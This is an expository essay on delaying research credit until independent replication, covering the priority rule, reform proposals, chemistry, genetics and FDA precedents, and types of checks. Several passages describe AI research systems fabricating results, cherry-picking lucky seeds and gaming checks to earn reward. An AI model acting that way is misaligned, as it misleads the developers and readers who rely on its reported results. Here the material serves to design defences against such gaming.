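# Independent Replication as a Delayed Reward for Research Claims

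## How research credit is paid, and the proposal to delay it

Replication-gated credit is a rule under which whoever makes a research claim receives credit for it only after someone else has independently confirmed it. Today, most credit comes at publication, usually before anyone outside the original team has tried to replicate the result. Scientists have proposed several versions of the rule, mainly in response to evidence that many published findings fail when another laboratory tests them. The same rule could apply to AI systems that do research and learn from rewards.

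A claim is one checkable statement of a result, such as that a certain compound reduces pain in mice, or that a change to a training method lowers a model's error rate on a named dataset. A paper usually contains several. Credit is whatever a researcher or research system gains from a claim: money, reputation, promotion or, for an AI system, reward in training. The replicator is the person, team or AI system that checks the claim. Replication is one of several kinds of check, and means testing the same claim with new data, new runs or a new implementation.

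### The priority rule

Research credit currently follows the priority rule, documented by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1957, under which whoever first publishes a finding gets the credit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, breaks the rule into four parts. First, only the first scientist or team to make a discovery is rewarded, and runners-up get little or nothing. Second, the reward is mainly prestige among peers, and any money follows from that. Third, prestige comes through prizes, promotions and discoveries that bear the discoverer's name. Fourth, since the twentieth century scientists have established priority by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal, with more prestige for a better journal and for more citations. This fourth part means that scientists are rewarded when they publish.

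Defenders of the rule point out that a published finding is a public good. Everyone can use it and its discoverer can no longer sell it, so the market gives little reason to produce one. Prestige gives scientists a reason, and because they earn it by publishing, it also encourages them to share their results. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens add that the desire for credit can improve the division of labor. Suppose two research programs seek the same vaccine and one looks more promising. Scientists who cared only about the truth would all join that one. Scientists who also want credit will notice that they would have to share it with many others there, so some will try the less promising program, as the community needs. Strevens argues that giving credit only to the first program to succeed divides scientists between the two in close to the best way for society, because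 the first discovery delivers all the benefit and the second adds nothing.

Romero objects that a winner delivers the benefit only if the finding holds up, and nothing in the process of establishing priority tests whether it does. Referees can judge whether the design, sample and analysis are sound enough that the experiment should give the same result again, but they do not run it. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in all, that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, people remembered words better if they were going to practice them *afterwards*. Two editors and four reviewers had evaluated the paper for a leading journal. When another group ran a replication in three labs and found no effect, the same journal rejected their report, saying it did not publish direct replications of any kind.

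Broader figures suggest that this case was not unusual. Scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research, in some cases under the original researchers' supervision, and succeeded with 11 percent. A sample of 53 famous papers cannot establish a failure rate for biology. More important for the question of credit, the papers that failed had collected about as many citations as the papers that held up.

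Folklore exaggerates how much the first publisher gains. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races in structural biology in which separate teams had independently finished work on the same molecule before a competitor's result became public. The team that came second received 21 percent fewer citations, or 44 percent of the pair's total, whereas a winner-take-all system would have left it with none. In this field a second paper mostly confirms the first, so an accidental replicator does fairly well. Someone who set out to replicate might not, because top journals rarely if ever accepted papers whose authors lost the race before submitting. But the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a penalty of 59 percent, and people race according to what they expect. In companion work, Hill and Stein found signs that such racing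 leads scientists to rush and lowers the quality of their results.

Scientists do not seem to admire what they think the system rewards. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 313 psychology researchers to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. By wide margins, more of them called the first the better and more ethical scientist, but more expected the second to get a job and keep it. The researchers were judging simplified descriptions, and hiring committees see much more. Still, if researchers already value certainty, a reform might need to change only what institutions reward and when.

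### Proposals to make credit wait

Ahmed Alkhateeb, then a postdoctoral cancer researcher at Harvard Medical School, argued in an essay for the science magazine Nautilus that recognition should depend on independent replication, and that the community should not accept a finding as true without it. Alkhateeb's reasoning was that scientists are driven chiefly by recognition and can win it without doing reliable work. In this view, citation counts do not help much, since referees can press authors to cite the referees' own work and editors can encourage citations to their own journal. Nor will new publishing formats change behavior while recognition still comes from the old sources. Alkhateeb listed four things the proposal would require: career rewards for replicators, a curated database of replication studies, tested metrics built on that database, and a way to introduce the metrics without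 disrupting the flow of science.

The essay drew a long discussion on the forum Hacker News, and Alkhateeb answered the critics in a follow-up in Nautilus, *Why We Shouldn't Accept Unrepeated Science* (2016). Asked who would pay, Alkhateeb replied that total funding might not have to rise, because researchers already repeat one another's work in order to build on it but rarely publish the results. This is the weakest part of the reply. Alkhateeb concedes that researchers have little reason to do such repeats with full rigor, and a check good enough to decide someone's promotion would presumably cost more than a quick repeat at the bench. As an incentive to replicate, Alkhateeb points to journals that accept studies before the results are in, but admits that the culture will be hard to change. Alkhateeb also concedes that unreplicated work should be neither penalized nor removed from scientific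 discussion, which matters for the design of the rule. But when candidates compete for the same post, giving one of them credit for replicated work puts the others at a disadvantage, even if no penalty is intended.

Waiting for replication makes it more likely that a rewarded claim is true. However, Romero points out that successful replication does not guarantee truth, since two laboratories can share the same miscalibrated instrument, and that scientists have sometimes established findings without any direct replication.

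In *Replicability*, Knutson suggested an r-index to credit scientists for replicated effects. It resembles the h-index, a common measure of a scientist's standing, which equals h when the scientist has published h papers with at least h citations each. The r-index would equal r when a scientist has documented r separate effects that others have independently replicated at least r times each. A high score would be hard to achieve. An r-index of 5 requires 25 successful replications by other people, and surveys cited by Romero found that direct replications make up less than 1 percent of published findings in the social sciences. The index counts only successes, so an effect with five successful replications and twenty failures would score as well as one with five successes and no failures. Knutson meant the index to complement citation measures, so scientists would still receive early credit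 through citations.

The most detailed proposal, Mogil and Macleod's *No publication without confirmation* (*Nature*, 2017), covers animal studies of treatments. A team would first explore freely, running small experiments without thresholds of statistical significance. It would then agree on a protocol with an independent laboratory, fixing the hypothesis, outcome measures and analysis in advance. That laboratory would run a blinded, randomized study with roughly six times the usual number of animals. The result would have to reach P < 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05, where P is the probability of data at least this extreme if the treatment did nothing. One paper would report both the exploration and the confirmation. Treatments that might soon be given to patients would need a further study across several sites, with animals of varied age, sex and strain.

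Mogil and Macleod favor the scheme because careless teams would bear the consequences of their own carelessness. A team that cherry-picks its data lowers its chance of passing the confirmatory trial, so it has a reason to try to disprove its hypothesis early. Confirmatory laboratories would earn fees or authorship and have less to gain from a positive result, which should help negative results get published. Mogil and Macleod expect the scheme to offset the extra animals it uses, because fewer people would chase weak findings. These are all predictions, and the article offers no trial of the scheme itself.

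The US National Institutes of Health, which has launched an initiative on replication, has since asked researchers the wider question of what science should measure and reward, in its 2026 *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact*. SPARC, a group that campaigns for open research, answered in its *Response to Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) that any single metric that decides rewards or funding can be gamed. This applies to an r-index as much as to a citation count.

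### Three versions of the rule

These proposals would delay different things. In the strictest version, nothing is published until a replicator has confirmed it. Mogil and Macleod come closest to this, but only for one kind of study, and they imagine journals requiring confirmation only eventually. While a result waits, other scientists cannot use, criticize or extend it. A competitor could also publish the same result first, so Mogil and Macleod would date priority from the day the two laboratories agreed on the plan.

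A milder version of the proposal lets researchers publish freely and delays only the credit. Vale and Hyman provide a rationale for it in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, although they were arguing for preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and count peer review as a first stage of validation. They divide priority into disclosure, which happens on a definite date, and validation, in which other scientists assess the work over months or years. Disclosure establishes who was first, while validation brings grants and promotions. But once a paper is public, readers can give it credit before it has been validated. A 2016 meeting of biologists, funders and journals, which Vale and Hyman report with approval, concluded that preprints should count as evidence of achievement in grant and job applications, which moves some credit even earlier. No single person or institution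 controls reputation among human researchers, so some credit would still come early under this version. The developer of an AI research system does control its training reward and can delay all of it.

Another option is to split the reward, giving part at submission for disclosing the work and the rest after a successful check. Deferred bonuses in banking work this way. A postdoc on a two-year contract could manage this more easily than a long wait for the whole reward, and a learning algorithm would get some signal early. But false claims earn the early part as easily as true ones, so its size matters a lot. A third party could also hold the later part in escrow until a stated condition is met.

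### Why AI research systems sharpen the question

An AI research system can make far more claims than a human laboratory, and reward shapes its behavior more directly. A laboratory may need years to produce a handful of claims, while an AI system can produce a manuscript in minutes for about a dollar. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure assigns a number to each output, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If fabricated results score well, training produces more fabrication, even without any intent to deceive.

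*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) shows what a quick reward might select for. Gaddipati and colleagues gave six AI research systems specifications drawn from eight outstanding papers at a leading machine learning conference and collected 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37, and each of those 10 then received three reviews from human experts. The experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations. One system had left template placeholders in place of dataset and metric names. The accepted papers included work from CycleResearcher, which writes text but runs no experiments, and the experts flagged that system least often, in 33 percent of evaluations. The ranking may be noise because there were so few papers. But Gaddipati and colleagues did not rerun any experiments, and expert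 readers, like automated reviewers, can fail to notice that a fluently described experiment never took place.

The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far behind current ones, so the 59 percent figure does not estimate the rate for today's systems. No one in the study trained a system on the reviewers' verdicts. If they had, every acceptance would have reinforced whatever behavior produced the paper, including inventing numbers.

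### A thousand claims

Suppose an AI research system submits 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true and 700 are false. These numbers are made up, and in practice nobody would know the split. A false claim can result from a lucky run as well as from fabrication. The developer wants to reward only the true claims. Between submission and reward, the claims go through several steps, each of which raises a question.

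1. The system submits each claim with what a stranger would need to test it: the code, the data and the seeds, which are the numbers that fix the random choices in a machine learning run. Is the package complete? Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems and found released code for 83 percent of them, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent.
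2. The developer decides which claims to check. Checks cost money, computing time and sometimes laboratory work. If there is not enough for all 1,000, which should go first?
3. The developer finds a replicator. Who would take the job, and for what reward? If the replicator is a copy of the system that made the claim, how independent is it?
4. The replicator runs the check. Is it enough to rerun the original code, or must the claim survive new data, or a setting that the original study never covered?
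5. Someone compares the two results and passes or fails the claim. How close do they have to be? Some false claims will pass and earn credit; these are wrongly released claims. Some true ones will fail and earn nothing; these are wrongly withheld claims.
6. Meanwhile the system goes on working without its reward. Can a learning algorithm connect a reward that arrives weeks late with the choice that earned it, and is there anything sensible to pay in the meantime?
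7. The developer pays for the claims that passed. Should some of the credit stay in reserve, and can the developer take credit back if a later check fails?
8. The system, having learned what earns credit, produces its next 1,000 claims. Will more of them be true, or will they mostly be easier to check?

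## Fields where acceptance already waits for a second result

Organic chemistry, human genetics and US drug regulation already have forms of reward that are withheld until a result is replicated, the oldest dating from 1921. In organic chemistry the reward is publication in one particular journal, in human genetics it is publication of a genetic finding, and in drug regulation it is permission to sell a drug. The US drug regulator moved away from requiring a second trial in 2026.

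### Organic Syntheses

The journal *Organic Syntheses* publishes a procedure for making a chemical compound only after checkers in a board member's laboratory have carried it out. Its *Instructions for Authors* require authors to first run every reaction at least twice at the scale they describe. The checkers must then complete at least two successful runs of each step, including at least one at the authors' full scale. Their yield (the amount of product as a share of the theoretical maximum) may fall no more than about 5 percent below the authors' figure, and the published article gives the checkers' yield.

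To keep checking affordable, the journal generally doesn't accept procedures in which any single reactant costs more than $500 for a full run. The checkers become co-authors. The instructions give them no deadline, but two runs of a short procedure probably take days or weeks of lab work, and longer when something goes wrong.

*Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that the journal rejected 7.5 percent of submitted articles between 2010 and 2016 because an editor's laboratory could not get close enough to the reported results. Danheiser was the journal's editor in chief. An earlier Danheiser editorial, quoted in *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) on the chemistry blog Depth-First, put the rate at about 12 percent for 1982–2005 and 3 to 5 percent more recently. These figures show no clear trend. They probably understate how much of organic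 chemistry would fail such a check, since the board screens proposals before inviting a full procedure and authors know that someone will repeat their work.

If a first attempt fails, the checkers ask the authors for advice and can amend the procedure. Faul and Brummond (2023), in *A Celebration of the Publication of the 100th Volume of Organic Syntheses*, describe a reaction that would not work in one laboratory with high-purity zinc. The reaction needed traces of lead in the zinc powder, and chemists now add a little lead chloride on purpose. A strict pass-or-fail rule would have wrongly withheld credit for this reaction, and perhaps nobody would have found out about the lead.

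In a century the journal has published more than 3,000 procedures covering about 7,000 reactions, while the chemistry database SciFinder has data on about 150 million. Chemists can also publish a reaction elsewhere without any check, so the journal withholds very little of their total credit. Where nobody demands a second synthesis, few chemists report one. Sholl (2026), in *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks*, searched for repeat syntheses of 130 of these materials, porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic molecules. Between 11 and 17 years after the original publications, 83 percent had no reported repeat, though some laboratories may have repeated the syntheses without publishing.

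### Human genetics

In the 1990s and early 2000s, geneticists looking for the causes of common diseases relied heavily on candidate-gene studies. They picked a gene that seemed biologically relevant and compared how often a variant of it occurred in people with and without the disease. Samples were small and there were many variants to test, so chance findings were common. In *A Comprehensive Review of Genetic Association Studies* (2002), Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues counted more than 600 reported associations. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, only 6 had replicated consistently.

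Some of the other 160 were true. In 2003 Kirk Lohmueller, Hirschhorn and colleagues pooled the follow-up studies of 25 associations and confirmed 8. Many of the follow-ups had been too small to detect a modest effect, so a rule that relied on any one of them would have withheld credit from true claims.

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues published *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, which tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of roughly 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the genes to depression, and as a group these genes were no more associated with it than other genes were. By then, researchers had published hundreds of papers on them and had presumably already received credit for that work.

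Journals had begun asking for replication by 1999, when an editorial in *Nature Genetics* said that a good report should ideally contain both an initial study and an independent replication. Replication became more urgent with genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants or more without choosing among them in advance. If 500,000 variants have no effect, about 25,000 will still pass the usual threshold of P < 0.05 by chance.

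In 2007 a working group convened by the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute published standards in *Nature* for replicating a link between a genetic variant and a trait. The replication sample should be independent of the first, large enough to detect the effect, and drawn from a similar population. The replicators should study the same trait or a very similar one, and test the same variant or a near-perfect stand-in for it. They should find an effect of similar size in the same direction, and the combined data should give stronger evidence than the first sample alone.

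The team that made the discovery often arranges the replication too, using volunteers recruited by other groups, and reports both results in one paper. This is less independent than a replication by an unconnected team. It is also fast, because the work left is mostly analysis if the second group has already collected its genetic data.

Findings from this period have held up far better. In 2019, David Howard and colleagues reported 102 genetic variants associated with depression and tested them in a separate sample of 1.3 million people. In that sample, 87 were significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of the other 15 may be real but weaker than they first appeared.

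It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from replication, because over the same years geneticists also moved to much larger samples and a far stricter threshold, P < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million tests. Andrew Skol and colleagues showed in 2006 that analyzing both samples together detects more true associations than using the second only to confirm the first. The second sample may therefore be more useful as extra data than as a separate test, at least when the main danger is chance. Pooling helps less if both samples share a bias.

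### Two trials for a new drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withhold far more than a journal can, because a company cannot sell a new drug without the agency's approval. Until 1962 companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Congress then required evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and people generally took the plural to mean two trials. The FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had approved under the old rule, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This shows the value of testing for effectiveness but provides little evidence about the value of a second trial.

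The company usually runs and pays for both trials, while the FDA reviews the plans and the data. The second trial therefore protects mainly against a drug passing by chance. According to *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625).

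One such test would wrongly release an average of 17 or 18 of the 700 false claims in the earlier example of 1,000, and requiring a claim to pass two would release fewer than one. But true claims must also pass twice, so if each test detects a true effect 90 percent of the time, 270 of the 300 true claims pass one test and 243 pass both. The calculation assumes that the two tests go wrong independently. As Prasad and Makary point out, several trials can all mislead if they compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure a dubious outcome.

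A pivotal trial, meaning one on which approval rests, can take years and costs between $30 million and $150 million by the estimates they cite. Companies often run two at the same time, so the second may add more cost than delay. The trade group BIO found that from 2011 to 2020, companies applied for approval of only about 58 percent of the drugs that entered phase 3, the stage of large trials before an application. The rest stopped for reasons that included safety, money and lack of effect.

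The two-trial standard had been weakening for years. A 1997 law let the FDA accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence". By 2020, more than half of that year's 49 new medicines had only one pivotal trial behind them, according to BioPharma Dive. In February 2026, Prasad, then head of the FDA's center for biological products, and Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. This evidence can come from animal studies, research on how the drug works, similar drugs, or patients treated outside a trial. The FDA may still ask for a second trial, for instance when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial has flaws.

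Prasad and Makary mainly argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, and that knowledge of biology now provides much of the confidence that a second trial once did. This argument has some merit, but most drugs that fail in phase 3 also had a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results, which is a reason for caution. They also expect reviewers to examine one trial more closely than they could examine two, which is possible but untested.

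The policy is not yet settled. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding revised draft guidance issued in June, explains how companies can rely on a single trial. In the accompanying notice, the FDA explained that it had dropped an earlier discussion of one trial as the legal and scientific equivalent of two, because a company with one trial must still supply confirmatory evidence. Public comments closed on September 22, and by December both officials had left their posts, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The same article reports that leaders of the European Medicines Agency, which accepts a single trial only when the result is exceptionally compelling, argued in September against making one trial a rigid default.

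### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant the reward early. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. A surrogate reward for a research claim would work much the same way.

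Sometimes the early measure is right. The leukemia drug imatinib won approval in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that deaths from the disease later fell sharply. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 after a trial in which fewer women gave birth before 37 weeks, but a larger trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The drug stayed on the market until 2023.

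Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to then still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance programs spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials. A company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales. Congress responded in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval.

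The confirmatory trials that do finish often fail to show a clinical benefit. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that had more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval and companies had withdrawn 10, while 7 remained unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. At least 9 drugs therefore gained regular approval without showing either, in many cases because the confirmatory trial had itself measured a surrogate. The typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period studied.

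### Conditions that most research lacks

All of these systems test narrow claims by methods agreed in advance. A chemist knows which yield the checkers will measure, and a drug company knows which outcome its trial will be judged on. In most other fields, the replicator must first decide what the claim is and which details of the original study matter, and the original researchers may reject those choices afterward.

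These fields also depend on someone who can withhold acceptance. The FDA has the most power to do this because there is no other route to the US market. Genetics journals could enforce their standards because enough of the leading ones adopted them. In other fields, an author whose journal demands a replication can usually send the paper to a different journal. An AI developer is closer to the FDA's position because it controls the training reward.

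Costs are bounded too, from $500 for a reactant to $150 million for a trial. Whether a cost is worth paying depends on the reward. Drug companies pay for enormous trials because a successful drug can earn billions, whereas a psychologist who paid to have a finding replicated would get little in return. Even so, the FDA does not generally require an outside group to repeat the trial, and geneticists often arrange their own replications. Of the three, only *Organic Syntheses* routinely sends the work to an outside laboratory, which it can do because it publishes few procedures and keeps them cheap.

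## Reproduction, replication and generalization as checks on gamed results

A rule that delays credit until a result has been checked rewards different things depending on the kind of check it requires. The chemists who check a procedure for *Organic Syntheses* have to run the reaction themselves, while someone checking a computational result may only need to download the original code and run it.

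### Four kinds of check

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original data and code. Replication uses new data, new runs or a new implementation. Generalization means the claim also holds in settings the original study did not cover, such as other datasets, models or populations. Robustness means a different but equally reasonable analysis of the original data gives a similar answer.

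Suppose a team claims that a new training method helps a model find fractures in X-ray images from one hospital. A replicator reproduces the result by running the team's code on the team's images. The replicator might test the result's robustness by changing the rule for excluding blurred images. Replication could mean training the model again with new seeds, rewriting the code from the method's description, or collecting new images at the same hospital. Images from a different hospital would test generalization.

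*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) documents how researchers have used "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducible research" for work whose figures a colleague could rebuild with a single command. Epidemiologists later kept "replication" for studies with independent data. Then a 2009 machine learning workshop paper swapped the two meanings, and others copied it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers. It reversed them in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. A rule that rewarded "replicated" claims would have required only a rerun of the original code under ACM's 2016 definitions, but an independently built experiment under its 2020 definitions.

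Sources still define these terms differently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) reserves replication for independent data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) counts rewriting the code as a test of robustness. For deciding credit, it makes sense to treat new code and new training runs as replication, because both can expose faults that a rerun would repeat.

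### Which faults each check catches

The table covers six ways a result can be wrong, whether by accident or because someone gamed it, and three of them need explaining. Test data leak into training when a model learns from information about the cases later used to test it. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat, and it is weak if researchers put little effort into making it work well. Overfitting to a benchmark means adjusting a method until it suits one standard test.

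| Fault | Reproduction | Robustness | Replication | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers | Catches them if the data and code don't produce them. Misses them if the author also invented the data. | Usually misses invented data, since other analyses can find the same built-in effect. | Usually catches them, since a new experiment won't contain the invented effect. | Usually catches them, but a failure could also mean that a real effect has narrow limits. |
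| Bug in shared code | Misses it, since the same code has the same bug. | Catches it if the analysts write their own code. | Catches it with new code. Misses it if new data go through the old code. | Misses it if the replicator reuses the old code in the new setting. |
| Lucky seed | Misses it, since the same seed brings the same luck. | Misses it if the analysts work from the saved runs. | Catches it with enough new seeds. A single new seed could be lucky too. | Usually catches it, since a new setting requires new runs. |
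| Test data leaking into training | Misses it, since the rerun has the same leak. | Catches it if the analysts separate training and test data afresh. Misses it if they start from the prepared files. | Catches it with correct new code or truly unseen test data. New seeds alone miss it. | Catches it if the new test data stay separate. Misses it if the leaky code prepares them. |
| Weak baselines | Misses them, since the comparison is equally unfair. | Catches them if the analysts tune both methods with equal care. | Misses them if the replicator keeps the original baselines. | Usually misses them, since a badly tuned rival can lose on every dataset. |
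| Overfitting to one benchmark | Misses it, since the benchmark is the same. | Mostly misses it, since the test questions are the same. | Catches some of it with new questions of the same kind. New seeds alone miss it. | Catches it, since the advantage shrinks or vanishes on other benchmarks. |

Reproduction catches only the first of these faults, and only when the author invented the numbers carelessly. It is still useful for AI research systems, because a system that writes up experiments it never ran would also have to invent working code and data, which is harder than inventing a results table.

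A leak in the released code is the most troublesome case, because a replicator who reruns the code will get the same inflated score and can confirm a false claim. Suppose a researcher fills gaps in a dataset with estimates calculated from all the records, then sets some records aside for testing. The training records now contain information from the test records, so the model may score better than it would on new cases.

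Such errors are common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found errors affecting 329 papers, with leaks in every field. It then examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All of those claims failed because of leaks, and the complex models turned out to be no better in any meaningful way. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a failure to reproduce because their definition of reproducibility requires the original data analysis to be correct. Under the narrower definition, a result affected by leaks can still count as reproducible.

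Reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. The same problem arises with AI research systems. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell if such systems had let test data leak. The model was right 45.5 percent of the time when it saw only the finished paper, no better than a coin toss, and 80.0 percent when it also saw the code and the logs of the system's work. The code and logs also raised its accuracy at detecting whether a system had tried several versions and reported only the one with the best test results, from 53.5 to 70.0 percent. The discarded versions may appear only in the logs, so a developer should collect the logs along with the final code.

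Lucky seeds are easier to catch, but only if the replicator changes the seed. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) describes a short program that moves one step up or down at random. With the seed 439, it takes ten steps up in a row, which should happen about once in a thousand tries, and every rerun with that seed gives the same result. Language researchers sometimes fix a single seed and present this as an aid to reproducibility, a practice that *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classes as risky. An AI research system could exploit the practice by trying many seeds and reporting only the best one. If a method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost a full point above the method's mean, and a reproduction with the same seed would confirm that score.

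Weak baselines can go unnoticed even in a good replication, because a replicator who follows the original design will keep the original comparison. Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which new machine learning methods often did no better than older ones after a more thorough search for good settings. To catch a weak baseline, someone has to question the experiment's design as well as its outcome.

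Reproduction can also fail when the claim is sound. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a result that would not reproduce because a software library had changed. The same project had retracted another claim that rested on a single seed. The two failures could look alike to a replicator, but only the second came from a flaw in the claim. The guide recommends recording the exact version of the model, the libraries and the scoring script, so that someone can trace a changed number to its cause.

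*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) recommends that researchers who plan to test a claim in a new setting with their own code first replicate it in the original setting. If they skip this step and get a different result, they won't know whether the new setting, their code or a problem with the original claim explains the difference.

### How often published results pass

Some of the best evidence on reproduction and robustness comes from SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Nature* published three papers from the program in April 2026, and the Center for Open Science summarizes them in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

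In the study of reproduction, Miske and 127 co-authors looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24 percent. They tested 143 papers and reproduced the numbers exactly for 54 percent and at least approximately for 74 percent. These figures rose to 77 and 91 percent when the original team had shared both data and code, and fell to 11 and 38 percent when the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful researchers may be more willing to share, so sharing might not explain the whole gap. But a developer that rewards claims can require both data and code, which most of these authors never had to provide. It should probably also accept approximate matches, since some of the 23 percent that missed an exact match despite shared data and code may have had only trivial discrepancies.

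In the study of robustness, Aczel and 490 co-authors had at least five analysts independently reanalyze each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses found an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Conclusions agreed more often, with 74 percent of reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24 percent finding no effect or an unclear one, and 2 percent finding an effect in the opposite direction. If a developer hired one analyst to check each claim, an author's credit would depend partly on which analyst was hired. Hiring five would reduce the role of luck but cost about five times as much.

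Reproduction, the easiest check, can't replace the others. About half of SCORE's replication attempts succeeded, and the Center for Open Science reports that reproducibility, robustness and replicability correlated only modestly with one another. A claim that reproduces exactly may therefore still have a poor chance of replicating.

SCORE's papers are fairly old, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing. A newer study covers articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 of these articles for the Institute for Replication, which organizes such checks. The outcome depended heavily on where a team started:

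| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partially reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Researchers turn raw data into a final dataset by cleaning it, excluding participants and constructing the variables they will analyze. They can steer a result during these steps, and a reproduction that starts from the final dataset skips all of them. Raw data were fully available for only 46.3 percent of the articles, so many of the failures in the second row may reflect missing files more than wrong results.

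The teams found a coding or reporting problem in about 63 percent of the articles. Most of these articles had only minor problems, but about a quarter of the whole sample had at least one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Some packages also seemed to have changed after publication. Such changes would seriously weaken a delayed-credit rule, because an author could repair or doctor the files while waiting for the check, so the developer should keep its own copy of every package from the day of submission.

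Reproduction on this scale used to need many volunteers, but it is beginning to require less human labor. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model work through 4,452 economics packages, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A developer who withheld credit from every article with a discrepancy would reward few of them, so someone still has to decide which discrepancies matter.

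### True claims that expire before the check

A claim about current AI models can be true when someone makes it and false by the time someone else checks it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about large language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44 percent of the claims had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had grown stronger.

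In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely made up citations, because models had improved and not because the original finding was a mistake. Most of the expired claims concerned failures of this kind, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. Claims about models' preferences and judgments tended to last longer. The 44 percent rate covers well-known claims about how models behave and may not apply to other AI research, such as work on training methods.

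Whether the author should lose credit depends first on what they claimed. "GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its citations in this test" describes one model at one time, so results from a newer model cannot refute it. "Language models invent most of their citations" also covers models that did not yet exist, and its author risks being wrong about them. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends that researchers identify the system they tested and date the claim. Many still generalize beyond the system they tested. Turner's blog post about Queen and Zou's work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), discusses an April 2026 article that compared students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

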